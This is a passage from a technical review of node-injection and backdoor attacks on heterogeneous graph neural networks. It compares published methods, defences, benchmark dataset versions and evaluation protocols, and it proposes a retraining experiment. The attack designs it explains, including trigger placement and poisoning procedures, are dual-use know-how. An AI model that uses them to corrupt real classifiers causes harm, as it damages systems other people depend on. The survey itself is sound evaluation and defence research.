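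A candidate's score combines how much it changes the victim's confidence in its predictions for nodes within two steps with the candidate's PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the graph. On the WikiCS graph, the full attack reduced the victim's accuracy from 76.3% to 61.4%. Without the confidence part, accuracy fell only to 66.8%. Without PageRank, it fell to 62.0%. That 0.6-point difference from the full attack is well within the variation between runs, so PageRank seems to add little.

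GraphTextack's results also support the use of simple controls. At a 5% rate on PubMed, GraphTextack reduced accuracy from 71.7% to 42.1%. A preferential-attachment baseline, which favours nodes that already have many edges, reduced it to 51.0%, about 70% of the same drop, without any search.

Typed edges would complicate this search. Combining the edge lists of a fake author and a fake paper could produce a node that breaks the schema, so the method should only combine candidates of the same type. The method also samples features by class, but only nodes of the target type have classes. In the academic graph, a tester could get around this by assigning each author the most common class among their papers. PageRank would probably favour links to subjects or conferences because they have so many edges.

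TIRBA, Lan and Yuan's target-aware reinforcement learning method, is designed to coordinate features and edges more closely. Its two branches, one for features and one for edges, exchange information and receive the target's representation. TIRBA then finds the victim model's second most likely class for the target and shifts the fake features towards the average of that class. In tests on two citation graphs, removing this shift weakened the attack more than removing any other part.

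Lan and Yuan use "heterogeneous action space" to mean only that their method chooses both features and edges. All their test graphs have a single node type, as do those used for JANUS and GraphTextack.

JANUS and TIRBA are about equally strong, although neither paper tests the other's method. With one fake node and one edge per target, JANUS raised the misclassification rate of a graph convolutional network by 41.6 points on Cora, 41.8 on Citeseer and 67.6 on PubMed. TIRBA raised it by 44.0, 42.4 and 65.1 points. These differences are too small to rank the methods, because the clean models and data splits differ.

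TIRBA always links the fake node directly to its target, which is a serious problem when edges are typed. If the graph has no citation edges, a fake paper cannot link to a target paper. A fake author can, but if that is its only edge, it has no effect on HAN. The only new paper-author-paper path leads from the target back to itself, and the target already counts as its own neighbour. The same fake author would affect RGCN, which averages over authors directly. A fake author can change HAN's prediction only if it links to at least two papers that don't already share an author.

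## When the model is trained on the altered graph

HeTa designs its fake nodes to work against a model with fixed weights. If those nodes are still in the graph at the next training run, the attack becomes poisoning and the new weights adapt to them. The attack's effect at test time therefore does not reliably predict its effect after retraining.

### Why damage can fade or grow

A simplified classifier shows both possibilities. Suppose a paper's own words indicate the right research area 80% of the time, and its authors' other papers do so 95% of the time. The classifier uses whichever clue was more accurate on the labelled training papers. On the clean graph, it uses the authors' other papers and gets 95% of test papers right.

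Fake authors now reverse the co-authorship clue for 40% of papers. A model trained earlier still follows that clue, so its accuracy on those test papers and the rest together is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%. What happens after retraining depends on where the fake authors attached:

| Papers with a reversed clue | Test accuracy, model trained before the attack | Test accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
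| 40% of test papers | 59% | 59% |
| 40% of training papers | 95% | 80% |
| 40% of both | 59% | 80% |

When the attack affects both training and test papers, the retrained model learns from the labelled papers that co-authorship is unreliable. It switches to the papers' words and recovers most of the loss. When the attack affects only test papers, the training data look normal, so retraining doesn't teach the model to rely less on co-authorship. An attack on only the training papers has no effect before retraining, but performance drops by 15 points afterwards because the model stops using co-authorship, which is still reliable for the test papers.

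Real HGNNs combine clues instead of choosing one, but they can make similar adjustments. RGCN can shrink the weight matrix for the author relation, and HAN can lower the weight of the paper-author-paper metapath (PAP). HAN uses the same PAP weight for every paper, so lowering it also reduces the useful information that papers without fake authors receive.

HeTa's loss counts only mistakes on test papers, so its damage may be mostly around those papers, where retraining helps least. But HeTa tunes the fake features and edges to one set of weights, and a retrained model has different weights. It is hard to predict which effect is larger, so the tester has to retrain the victim model for each injection.

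### Labels on fake nodes: NIPA and NICKI

A fake author on ACM has no class, so it affects training only through its neighbours. A fake paper may also receive a label and join the training set. The benchmark version of ACM has about 726 labelled training papers. At a 1% injection rate, 109 labelled fake papers would make up 13% of the training set.

NIPA, an early poisoning attack on ordinary graphs, lets the attacker choose those labels. *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats the attack as a sequence of decisions. At each step, NIPA picks a fake node and another node to connect it to, then sets the fake node's label. Its reward depends on how many nodes a classifier gets wrong on the altered graph.

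Splitting each step into three choices makes the search manageable. On the Cora citation graph, which has 2,708 nodes and seven classes, adding 27 fake nodes gives about 517,000 combinations of fake node, neighbour and label. Choosing the three one after another means comparing 2,769 options: 27 fake nodes, 2,735 possible neighbours and 7 labels.

Sun and colleagues report that NIPA did more damage than earlier global attacks. But the attacker must control the fake nodes' labels, which is plausible if users classify their own entries and much less so if an editor does. On a heterogeneous graph, NIPA would also have to exclude neighbours that the schema forbids, and it would have no label to choose for fake nodes outside the target type.

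NICKI, the attack in *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues, 2023), does not assume that the attacker chooses the fake nodes' labels. The attack aims to make the model classify nodes of one class (the target class) as another (the base class). The fake nodes imitate the features and connections of base-class nodes, so that whoever labels the data will probably assign them to the base class.

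NICKI also places the fake nodes close to the target class in the model's internal representation. The model is then trained on nodes that carry the base label but lie near the target class. Sharma and colleagues expect this to shift the boundary between the classes so that the fake nodes, and real nodes near them, fall on the base side. The attack works by changing the weights the model learns, so testing it on a model trained before the injection would miss most of the effect.

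NICKI encodes the fake nodes with a graph autoencoder, a network that learns compact node representations. It scores possible features, selects the best within a budget, and then uses the selected features to score possible edges. It also trains a surrogate model at every iteration to approximate the victim model's response.

Sharma and colleagues report that classification accuracy fell by up to 42%. Such a figure needs care when an attack targets one class, because accuracy on that class can fall much further than overall accuracy. If the target class held a third of the nodes and its accuracy fell by 42 points, overall accuracy would fall by only 14 points, provided the other classes were unaffected.

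### Three backdoors for heterogeneous graphs

Most work on poisoning heterogeneous graphs concerns backdoors. The three main attacks all relabel some real training nodes as a class the attacker chooses and attach a trigger to each, so the model learns to associate the trigger with that class. An attacker who can only register new entries could add some of the triggers but could not change the labels.

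*HeteroBA* (Gao and Zhao, 2025) creates a new trigger node for each poisoned node. The triggers are author or field nodes on ACM, papers on DBLP, and directors or actors on IMDB. HeteroBA generates each trigger's features by copying the statistics of real nodes. It then links the trigger to the poisoned node and to a few existing nodes that lie near members of the desired class.

The attack uses a surrogate model to rank those existing nodes, either by attention weights or by how similar each node's representation is to the rest. In the published algorithm, neither ranking depends on the poisoned node, so every trigger gets the same neighbours. This probably makes the pattern easier to learn. It also makes the pattern easier to detect, because a few real nodes gain an edge from every trigger.

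HGBA (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack*) adds edges but no nodes during training. It uses one existing node of the target type as the trigger and connects each poisoned node to it along a metapath, with one new edge per poisoned node. On ACM, for example, the new edge might link a poisoned paper to an author of the trigger paper. The attack uses the metapath that gives the best classification on its own, which is paper-author-paper on ACM, author-paper-conference-paper-author on DBLP, and movie-director-movie on IMDB.

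After training, the attacker can activate HGBA in two ways. They can connect their own node to the original trigger node, or inject a copy of the trigger node and connect it to someone else's node.

*HeteroHBA* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) again injects trigger nodes, but gives them more varied features and neighbours. It first selects possible neighbours by saliency, which measures how strongly a surrogate's prediction responds to each node. A generator then produces features and edges suited to each poisoned node, with extra losses that keep the features realistic and discourage identical edges. Training alternates between a few updates of the surrogate on the poisoned graph and an update of the generator, which avoids a full training run for every candidate.

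The table gives average attack success rates, the percentage of nodes with triggers that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. The HeteroBA and HeteroHBA rates are averages over three models and three chosen classes, calculated from the published results. The HGBA rates are averages over six models with one chosen class.

| Attack | ACM | DBLP | IMDB | Training budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
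| HeteroBA, neighbours chosen by clustering | 99.4% | 81.8% | 94.8% | 5% of target-type nodes poisoned |
| HGBA, attacker's own node | 87.3% | 93.4% | 83.4% | Additions equal to 1% of the training graph's nodes and edges |
| HGBA, copied trigger | 89.7% | 92.9% | 88.9% | Same as above |
| HeteroHBA | 98.4% | 98.1% | 96.2% | 5% of target-type nodes poisoned |

The HeteroBA row uses author, paper and director triggers. The budgets measure different things. Poisoning 5% of DBLP's 4,057 authors takes about 203 fake papers, an injection rate of only 0.8% of all nodes in the graph. But Gao and Zhao train on 70% of the authors, so the relabelled authors make up about 7% of the training labels.

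Some triggers would also be conspicuous. Poisoning 5% of ACM's 3,025 papers with field triggers would add about 151 fields to the 56 real ones. IMDB has one director edge per film on average, so a director trigger usually gives a film a second director. HGBA does the same when it links films through an existing director.

### How much the choice of neighbours matters

Gao and Zhao also tested HeteroBA with randomly chosen neighbours. Averaged over the same models and classes, the success rates were:

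| Trigger | Clustering | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, author | 99.4% | 87.3% | 78.8% |
| ACM, field | 67.6% | 82.6% | 86.5% |
| DBLP, paper | 81.8% | 85.9% | 59.7% |
| IMDB, director | 94.8% | 91.7% | 83.0% |
| IMDB, actor | 77.3% | 83.7% | 68.3% |

Careful choices helped most on DBLP, but random choices worked best for field triggers on ACM. Neither ranking method was consistently better than the other. Gao and Zhao say the attention method scored perfectly against HAN on ACM, but their own results for author triggers range from 37% to 79%.

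HeteroBA's success also depended on the share of nodes poisoned. It was usually low at 1% and rose sharply at higher rates, though in a few cases 1% was enough for a fairly strong attack.

These scores do not show how much the model learned from the poisoned labels. Each trigger links a victim to nodes around the attacker's chosen class, which could change the prediction even if the model had never seen a trigger in training. To separate the two effects, a tester would attach the same triggers to test nodes and classify them with a model trained on the clean graph. Gao and Zhao did not include this control.

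HeteroHBA's results call into question whether the attack needs fake nodes. Gao and colleagues tested a version that connects poisoned nodes to existing neighbours without injecting a trigger node. This version succeeded against HGT and SimpleHGN almost 100% of the time on ACM and 99% of the time on DBLP, slightly more often than the full attack. The injected nodes helped mainly against HAN and on IMDB.

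Comparisons with other attacks are also unreliable, because reported success rates for the same attack differ widely between papers. HeteroBA and HeteroHBA were both compared with CGBA, a backdoor that alters only features. On DBLP, Gao and Zhao measured an average success rate of 93% for CGBA, while Gao and colleagues measured 26%, even though both papers list the same graph size, models and data split. HGBA succeeded every time against HAN on ACM in the tests by Chen and colleagues, but in the HeteroHBA tests its success rate was between 1% and 41%, depending on the chosen class.

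Some of the disagreement over HGBA may come from how the testers attach triggers. Chen and colleagues found that attaching triggers to many test nodes at once could raise or lower the success rates of older backdoors, because the triggers affect one another's neighbourhoods. So they attach one trigger at a time and restore the graph afterwards. This is a fair way to measure one activation, but it doesn't show what happens when many attackers activate the backdoor together.

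### Backdoors under defences

Gao and Zhao did not test HeteroBA against any defence. They measured how closely the trigger nodes' features and degrees matched those of real nodes, on a scale where 1 means identical. Author triggers on ACM scored 0.72 to 0.86 and field triggers only 0.35 to 0.39. The score does not account for how many fake nodes are added or how many edges each real neighbour gains.

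HGBA and HeteroHBA both faced defences that remove suspicious parts of the graph before training. Pruning removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. E-SAGE looks for edges with an unusual influence on predictions. Outlier removal discards nodes that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly. The table gives average success rates, with HGBA activated by a copied trigger:

| Attack and defence | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
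|---|---|---|---|
| HGBA, no defence | 89.7% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| HGBA, pruning | 90.9% | 76.9% | 43.7% |
| HGBA, E-SAGE | 91.6% | 74.0% | 41.5% |
| HeteroHBA, no defence | 98.4% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| HeteroHBA, pruning | 89.1% | 95.1% | 81.4% |
| HeteroHBA, outlier removal | 88.6% | 99.0% | 71.1% |
| HeteroHBA, clustering defence | 98.4% | 98.1% | 87.8% |

Pruning and E-SAGE weakened HGBA only on DBLP and IMDB, where they also made the models less accurate on nodes without triggers. Pruning reduced Micro-F1 on those nodes from 88.6 to 79.1 on DBLP and from 58.6 to 53.5 on IMDB. On ACM, a more aggressive version of pruning reduced Micro-F1 on nodes without triggers to 67.1, but the backdoor still succeeded 93.4% of the time.

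Gao and colleagues designed the clustering defence themselves. It splits the features of each node type into two clusters and, if the clusters are far enough apart, treats the nodes in the smaller one as fake. It then cuts those nodes' edges and relabels the real nodes they were attached to, using the labels of similar nodes. On ACM and DBLP, HeteroHBA's success rates with and without the defence match to four decimal places for every model and class. The most likely explanation is that the defence flagged none of the fake nodes in those two datasets.

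The HeteroHBA paper describes the effects of pruning and outlier removal as mostly minor, although outlier removal cut the attack's success rate on IMDB by 25 points. It also acknowledges in its conclusion that defences that perturb edges can noticeably weaken the attack.

Models built to resist attacks did little against HGBA. Chen and colleagues trained HAN with RoHe, a defence that gives untrusted neighbours zero weight, and the attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 97.3% on ACM, from 100% to 99.9% on DBLP and from 91.0% to 89.3% on IMDB. RoHe is designed to ignore neighbours that look unhelpful, but the poisoned labels make the trigger a very good predictor of the chosen class. A defence that works well at test time can therefore still fail when the attacker influences which neighbours the model learns to rely on.

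### Why backdoor success does not measure general damage

A backdoor attacker wants the model to stay accurate on nodes without triggers, because a large drop would make the owner suspicious. HeteroHBA therefore trains its surrogate on correct labels for those nodes. A global attacker wants to lower accuracy across the whole graph. If only 5% of test nodes have a trigger, a backdoor that misclassifies all of them can lower overall accuracy by at most 5 points, unless accuracy also drops on the other nodes.

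The reported losses on nodes without triggers are mostly small. HGBA reduced average Micro-F1 by 1.6 points on ACM and 3.0 on DBLP, but on IMDB the poisoned models scored 1.5 points higher than the clean ones. HeteroBA usually lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The largest exception was HAN on ACM with field triggers chosen by attention, where it fell by 14 points for one of the chosen classes.

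HeteroHBA reports that poisoning improved SimpleHGN's accuracy on IMDB by 24.7 points for one chosen class. It gives the clean model's accuracy as 79.1%, which would put the poisoned model's accuracy at an impossible 103.8%. These figures therefore cannot be used as evidence that the attack has no side effects on that model. For the other combinations of graph and model, the change in accuracy ranges from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 4.0.

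A high success rate can also result from general damage to the model. A model that put every node in the attacker's chosen class would have a success rate of 100% without having learned any trigger. Something close to this may have happened on ACM when Chen and colleagues adapted DPGBA, a backdoor for ordinary graphs that injects small groups of nodes. The success rate was 100%, but RGCN's Micro-F1 on nodes without triggers fell from 91.89 to 52.46. Reporting how often the model puts nodes from other classes in the chosen class when they have no trigger would help detect this problem.

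The same experiments provide some of the best available evidence on how HGNNs perform after training with injected nodes. Chen and colleagues tested five older backdoors, adding extra nodes of other types so that the triggers fit the schema. They then retrained six models on each of three graphs and measured Micro-F1 on nodes without triggers:

| Attack | Clean graph | Budget of 1% | Budget of 10% |
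|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups, features copied from real nodes (SBA-SAMPLE) | 79.67 | 79.88 | 78.44 |
| DPGBA | 79.67 | 73.65 | 69.29 |
| Average of all five backdoors | 79.67 | 78.81 | 76.41 |

Three of the six models are ordinary GNNs that run on a single metapath graph. On ACM, DPGBA did little harm to those three but lowered the scores of RGCN, HetGNN and HAN by 31 to 39 points. Training on a graph with injected nodes can evidently degrade some HGNNs badly.

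The random groups are the closest to a random control. Even at the larger budget, they cause a drop of only about 1.2 points, which suggests that models can adapt to a fair number of poorly chosen fake nodes. But all five attacks also relabel the poisoned nodes, so neither result isolates the effect of injection. None of the attacks was designed to lower overall accuracy, either.

### Clean training, test-time injection and retraining

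No published study seems to inject typed nodes before training, leave all real labels unchanged, and report the overall accuracy of a retrained HGNN. The malware test by Hou and colleagues is close because it measured a retrained detector, but that detector was not an HGNN, and the attack aimed to hide chosen malware.

The missing experiment is fairly simple. Let $F(\theta, G)$ be the Micro-F1 over the real test nodes when a model with weights $\theta$ runs on graph $G$. As before, $G'$ is the graph with fake nodes, $\theta^*$ are the weights learned from the clean graph, and $\theta^*(G')$ are those learned from the altered one. The tester compares three conditions:

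| Condition | Graph for training | Graph for testing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | $G$ | $G$ | $F(\theta^*, G)$ |
| Test-time injection | $G$ | $G'$ | $F(\theta^*, G')$ |
| Retraining | $G'$ | $G'$ | $F(\theta^*(G'), G')$ |

The damage at test time is the first score minus the second, and the damage after retraining is the first minus the third. The fake nodes, their features and their edges must be identical in the last two conditions. All three conditions should use the same data split and random seed for the starting weights. Repeating the comparison with several seeds and averaging the differences shows whether a gap is larger than the normal variation between training runs.

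Retraining should start from fresh weights, since continuing from the clean model would leave it partly adapted to the old graph. Performance on real validation nodes in the altered graph should determine when training stops, because an owner unaware of the attack would use the same rule. If a node type uses one-hot features, the retrained model could learn weights for fake-node columns that the clean model lacks. Using an encoding that works for both models avoids confusing this difference with the effect of retraining.

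Running the retrained model on the clean graph gives another score, $F(\theta^*(G'), G)$, without extra training. It shows what would happen if the owner deleted the fake nodes but kept the model. In the example at the start of this section, accuracy would return to 95% if the attack had affected only test papers. If it had affected the training papers, accuracy would stay at 80% until the owner retrained the model on the clean graph, because the existing model would still not use co-authorship.

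The fake nodes should have no labels in the main experiment. A second version could add labeled fake papers, first with the class their features suggest, as NICKI's disguise is meant to achieve, and then with labels the attacker chooses, as in NIPA. Keeping these runs separate shows how much of the damage comes from the labels and how much from the edges and features.

The main experiment takes 60 training runs, covering four models, five seeds and three graphs (clean, attacked, and with random injection). HeTa could supply the attacked graph, but it optimises its nodes against fixed model weights. If its damage disappeared after retraining, a stronger poisoning attack might still succeed. Such an attack could use HeteroHBA's alternating procedure, briefly training a surrogate on the altered graph, then updating the generator to increase errors on unlabelled papers, and repeating both steps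 without changing any real label.

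## Running the test on ACM, DBLP and IMDB, and reading the scores

Most published attacks on HGNNs use ACM, DBLP and IMDB, so a tester who wants comparable results will probably use them too. *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (2026) still treats them as standard benchmarks for node classification. But each name covers several datasets with different sizes, node types and labels, so a score for "HAN on ACM" means little unless the reader knows which ACM dataset was used.

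### What the graphs contain

ACM contains computer science papers published at KDD, SIGMOD, SIGCOMM, MobiCOMM and VLDB. The model predicts whether a paper belongs to databases, wireless communication or data mining. Papers connect to authors and subjects, and in some versions to terms and other papers.

In DBLP, the model classifies 4,057 authors by research area. *HGOT* (2025) lists the areas as databases, data mining, machine learning and information retrieval. Authors connect only to papers. Papers also connect to the dataset's 20 conferences and, in most versions, to terms. An attacker therefore cannot link a fake author directly to a real one, but can link a fake paper to several real authors.

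In IMDB, the model predicts a film's genre, and the film's neighbours are its actors and director. *Graph Neural Networks with a Distribution of Parametrized Graphs* (2023) lists 4,661 film-director edges and 13,983 film-actor edges for the version that HeTa attacks. There are exactly three times as many actor edges as director edges, which suggests that every film has one director and three actors. If so, adding a fake actor to a film would give it four actors when every other film has three, and counting each film's actors would reveal the fake. The two counts add up to exactly half of the 37,288 edges usually listed for IMDB, which confirms that the usual total includes both directions.

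IMDB nodes are also much harder to classify. The models in HeTa's tests classify about 90% of nodes correctly on the clean versions of ACM and DBLP, but only 52% to 59% on IMDB, so an attack has much less room to lower accuracy there.

### One name, several datasets

Wang and colleagues took HeTa's ACM and DBLP graphs from the Heterogeneous Graph Benchmark (HGB) of Lv and colleagues. They took its IMDB graph from the code release for *Graph Transformer Networks*, the paper that introduced GTN, instead of using HGB's version. The tests of the backdoor attack *HeteroBA* use different versions of all three graphs.

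| Graph and version | Nodes | Listed edges | Node types | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM in HGB, used for HeTa | 10,942 | 547,872 | 4 | 3 |
| ACM in the GTN release | 8,994 | 25,922 | 3 | 3 |
| ACM in HeteroBA | 11,252 | 34,864 | 3 | 3 |
| DBLP in HGB, used for HeTa | 26,128 | 239,566 | 4 | 4 |
| DBLP in the GTN release | about 18,400 | 67,946 | 3 | 4 |
| DBLP in HeteroBA | 26,198 | 242,142 | 4 | 3 |
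| IMDB in the GTN release, used for HeTa | 12,772 | 37,288 | 3 | 3 (HeTa lists 4) |
| IMDB in HeteroBA | 11,616 | 34,212 | 3 | 3 |
| IMDB in HGB | 21,420 | 86,642 | 4 | 5 |

The versions of ACM differ mostly in which edges they keep. The GTN release has only paper-author edges (9,936) and paper-subject edges (3,025), for a total of 25,922 when each is counted in both directions. HGB adds citations and terms, which raises the total to 547,872, about 21 times as many. If HGB has about as many author and subject edges as the GTN release, they make up only about 5% of its total. An attack that adds 545 edges increases the edge count by about 2.1% in the GTN release but only 0.1% in HGB, even though the papers are the same.

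Versions that look identical also differ slightly. *Heterogeneous Deep Graph Infomax* (2019) uses a version of ACM with 3,025 papers and 3,025 paper-subject edges, like the GTN release, but with 9,744 paper-author edges instead of 9,936 and 1,870 feature columns instead of 1,902. A generator trained to produce feature vectors for one version would produce vectors of the wrong length for the other.

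The version of ACM in *HeteroBA* appears to contain about 4,020 papers, roughly a thousand more than the other versions. *HeteroBA* averages attack success rates over three runs, and nearly all its rates on ACM match fractions with a denominator of 603, which would mean 201 poisoned test papers per run. Since 5% of the papers are poisoned for testing, this would imply a total of about 4,020. Poisoning 5% of the papers for training would then take about 201 trigger nodes, compared with 151 on a graph with 3,025 papers.

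HeteroBA's DBLP has 70 more nodes than HGB's, and its description lists three research areas, while other papers list four. It is unclear whether the dataset is different or the description is wrong. The number of terms also varies. HGB's DBLP has 7,723, *HGOT* lists 8,789, and *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* leaves terms out.

The 11,616-node IMDB is easier to trace. *GCN for HIN via Implicit Utilization of Attention and Meta-paths* (2020) lists 4,278 films, 2,081 directors and 5,257 actors, with 17,106 edges before doubling. *Masked Language Models are Good Heterogeneous Graph Generalizers* (2025) gives the same numbers and three genres: action, comedy and drama. HGB's much larger IMDB also has keywords as nodes. *Addressing Graph Heterogeneity and Heterophily from A Spectral Perspective* (2024) lists the HGB version's genres as action, comedy, drama, romance and thriller.

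In HGB's IMDB, a film can belong to several genres. HeTa's margin loss compares the probability of one true class with that of the strongest wrong class, so HeTa would need a different loss to attack a film that is both a comedy and a romance.

Wang and colleagues list four classes for HeTa's IMDB dataset, but an extended version of *Graph Transformer Networks* (GTN) gives three for the same 12,772 nodes and 37,288 edges. The GTN release's training, validation and test sets include only 2,939 films, although the edge counts suggest there are 4,661. The remaining films, which have no genre label, may have become a fourth class in the code, or the 4 may be a typing error. In the first case, HeTa's clean scores on IMDB would not be comparable with those in other papers.

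Data splits also vary. The training set has 300 films in the GTN release and 400 in *GCN for HIN via Implicit Utilization of Attention and Meta-paths*, while *HeteroBA* uses 70% of all the films, which would be nearly 3,000. A model trained on ten times as many labels may respond quite differently to the same fake nodes, so a test report should name the release and give the number of nodes of each type, edges in each relation, labelled nodes in each class, and nodes in each split.

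### A protocol for the test

The following procedure works for both test-time injection and retraining:

1. Choose a release and save the lists of training, validation and test nodes. Use the same lists for every model and attack, and repeat the test on several splits.
2. Tune each victim model on the clean graph, using only the validation nodes to choose settings.
3. Record the clean scores and compare them with published ones.
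4. Generate the attack, a random control and a low-degree control, with the same number of fake nodes of each type and the same number of fake edges in each relation.
5. Run several victims on the same altered graphs, including at least one metapath model and one relation-based model.
6. Score only the real test nodes, and record how many nodes the model assigns to each class.
7. Repeat everything with at least five random seeds, and report the average damage with its standard deviation.

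Step 2 is sometimes skipped. Lv and colleagues found that the code for RSHN, a published HGNN, had no validation set. It tuned settings on the test nodes and reported the best test accuracy from any point in training. When they trained plain GAT the same way, it scored 100% on two datasets. A victim model selected this way has an inflated clean score, which makes an attack appear more damaging than it is.

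Tuning also affects which parts of an attack can work. In HGB, each model can be run on all the original features, only the features of the target type, or one-hot vectors for every node. If a tester uses the validation nodes to choose among these, the resulting victim may ignore author features. The features generated for a fake author would then have no effect, although its edges could still do damage. The choice of input therefore belongs in the report beside the victim's name.

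Comparing clean scores with published ones can reveal a poorly tuned victim model. This is possible for HeTa's ACM and DBLP graphs because they come from HGB. HAN's clean Micro-F1 on both graphs is within 0.01 of the scores Lv and colleagues reported in HGB. But RGCN scores 0.884 on ACM, compared with 0.914 in HGB, and HGT scores 0.912 on DBLP, compared with 0.935. The standard deviations in HGB are under 0.01, so these gaps are probably not due to chance. Differences in the split, implementation or tuning could explain them.

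This makes it harder to say which HGNN resists the attack best. It does not invalidate HeTa's results for those models, since a model that performs poorly is not necessarily vulnerable to attack.

### What the two F1 scores measure

For each class, the F1 score combines precision (how many of the nodes assigned to the class belong there) with recall (how many of the nodes that belong there the model finds):

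$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

$TP_c$ counts the nodes that the model correctly assigns to class $c$, $FP_c$ the nodes it wrongly assigns there, and $FN_c$ the nodes of class $c$ that it assigns elsewhere. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the per-class F1 scores, so a small class counts as much as a large one. Micro-F1 adds up the counts over all classes before computing F1. It equals accuracy when each node has exactly one label, because every mistake is then a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. This equality does not hold for HGB's IMDB, where films can have several genres.

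Comparing the two scores can show what kind of mistakes a model makes. Suppose it gives every node the same label, and a share $q$ of the nodes really has that label. Precision for that class is $q$ and recall is 1, so its F1 is $2q/(1+q)$. The F1 of every other class is 0. With $C$ classes, this gives

$$\text{Micro-F1} = q, \qquad \text{Macro-F1} = \frac{2q}{C(1+q)}.$$

If three classes are equally common, a model that assigns every node to the same class would get a Micro-F1 of 0.33 and a Macro-F1 of only 0.17. A model that chose labels at random would score 0.33 on both. A large gap between the two scores is a sign that the model has stopped predicting some classes.

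### HeTa's results

The table gives the Micro-F1 scores that Wang and colleagues report for HeTa. The last column gives Macro-F1 at the highest injection rate. The victim models are trained on the clean graph, and their parameters stay fixed during the attack.

| Graph | Victim | Clean | 1% | 2% | 5% | Macro-F1 at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | HAN | 0.905 | 0.558 | 0.518 | 0.344 | 0.182 |
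| ACM | HGT | 0.908 | 0.801 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.682 |
| ACM | SimpleHGN | 0.937 | 0.702 | 0.679 | 0.351 | 0.197 |
| ACM | RGCN | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.667 | 0.555 | 0.524 |
| DBLP | HAN | 0.929 | 0.831 | 0.602 | 0.498 | 0.450 |
| DBLP | HGT | 0.912 | 0.862 | 0.811 | 0.736 | 0.735 |
| DBLP | SimpleHGN | 0.929 | 0.674 | 0.660 | 0.648 | 0.627 |
| DBLP | RGCN | 0.908 | 0.675 | 0.593 | 0.544 | 0.515 |
| IMDB | HAN | 0.536 | 0.411 | 0.358 | 0.288 | 0.247 |
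| IMDB | HGT | 0.563 | 0.521 | 0.510 | 0.460 | 0.462 |
| IMDB | SimpleHGN | 0.587 | 0.448 | 0.420 | 0.351 | 0.283 |
| IMDB | RGCN | 0.525 | 0.404 | 0.373 | 0.325 | 0.340 |

The damage is large in most cases and increases with the injection rate for every model. At 1%, Micro-F1 falls by an average of 20.5 points on ACM, 15.9 on DBLP and 10.7 on IMDB. The losses vary widely around these averages. For example, at the same rate, HAN loses 34.7 points on ACM, while HGT loses only 4.2 on IMDB.

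HAN's loss on ACM is too large to come only from papers with a fake neighbour. At 1%, the attacker has 545 edges, enough to give a fake neighbour to at most about 26% of the 2,118 test papers in HGB's split. Some papers without one must therefore have changed predicted class too, as one would expect from a metapath model. Scoring the two groups separately would show how much of the damage reaches papers without a fake neighbour.

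At 5%, HAN on ACM almost certainly no longer distinguishes the classes. A model that gave every paper the same label and got HAN's Micro-F1 of 0.344 would have a Macro-F1 of 0.170, and HAN's is 0.182. SimpleHGN's Macro-F1 is 0.197, where a single-label model with the same Micro-F1 would have 0.173. The small excess suggests that a few papers still get other labels. Averages over five runs can't prove this, since some runs may have collapsed completely and others only partly. However, Wang and colleagues also plotted the labels that the attacked models assign and found that the share of each label changed most on ACM.

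A collapse like this is severe but easy to notice. An owner who saw nearly every new paper classified as a database paper would investigate, whatever the degree distribution looked like. RGCN lost less accuracy on ACM, and its Macro-F1 of 0.524 is close to its Micro-F1 of 0.555, so it still spreads its predictions over the classes. An attacker who wanted to avoid attention might prefer that outcome.

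HAN on IMDB differs in that it seems to use several labels but assign them wrongly. At 5%, its Macro-F1 of 0.247 is well above the 0.149 of a model that uses only one label, but its Micro-F1 of 0.288 is below the 0.333 that random guessing would score on three equally common genres.

Clean scores on IMDB are so low that the raw drop can be misleading. Dividing the drop by the clean model's lead over random guessing corrects for this. If guessing scores one third on both graphs, HGT loses about 18% of its lead on IMDB at a 1% rate and 19% on ACM, although the raw drops of 4.2 and 10.7 points make ACM look far more vulnerable. This comparison assumes that IMDB has three classes. With four, HGT would lose only 13% of its lead there.

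HGT loses the least accuracy on all three graphs at every injection rate. It may be more robust, or HeTa's surrogate may just approximate it poorly, since the surrogate has one fixed weight per relation, whereas HGT computes attention separately for each edge. HGAttack reduced HGT's score on IMDB from 61.0 to 25.2 with a single edge change per target, so HGT can fail on that graph. An injection attack designed directly against HGT would help distinguish the two explanations.

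### Weak baselines

Wang and colleagues conclude that HeTa beats every earlier attack on every graph and model, and their main table supports this for the three baselines it includes. But none of these baselines is a global node injection attack, and the adaptations used in the experiments favour HeTa.

FGA and the attack of Zhang and colleagues (which the HeTa paper calls RoHe-attack) could change edges only around randomly chosen test nodes, and the number of these test nodes matched HeTa's number of fake nodes. Wang and colleagues counted any existing node that gained an edge to a target as "injected", though its features stayed the same. The baselines add no nodes and cannot choose features or pick easy targets, even though the budgets look equal.

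At a 5% rate, this setup concentrates 2,735 edge changes on 547 papers, about 26% of the test set. RoHe-attack lowered HAN's Micro-F1 on ACM by 18.0 points. If the damage stayed among the targets, the attack must have succeeded on about 70% of them. It could probably have done far more damage with the same number of edges, since 2,735 is enough to give each of the 2,118 test papers one new edge. In Zhang and colleagues' original tests, one added edge per target reduced HAN's Micro-F1 on ACM by almost 40 points. That result comes from a different version of ACM, and changes for different targets might interfere with each other. Still, an attack that spread its edges more widely would be a much stronger baseline than the one in HeTa's table.

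G2A2C injects nodes, but it also had to use randomly chosen targets. On ACM it lowered Micro-F1 by at most about 1 point, even at a 5% rate, but on DBLP it lowered HGT's score by 10.1 points. FGA ran out of memory on DBLP, which leaves only two baselines for that graph.

The main table also has no random-injection baseline. The closest substitute is the version of HeTa with random edges, which keeps the surrogate's choice of relations and the generated features. Without a fully random control, it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the attack's design and how much from adding any 547 nodes to the graph.

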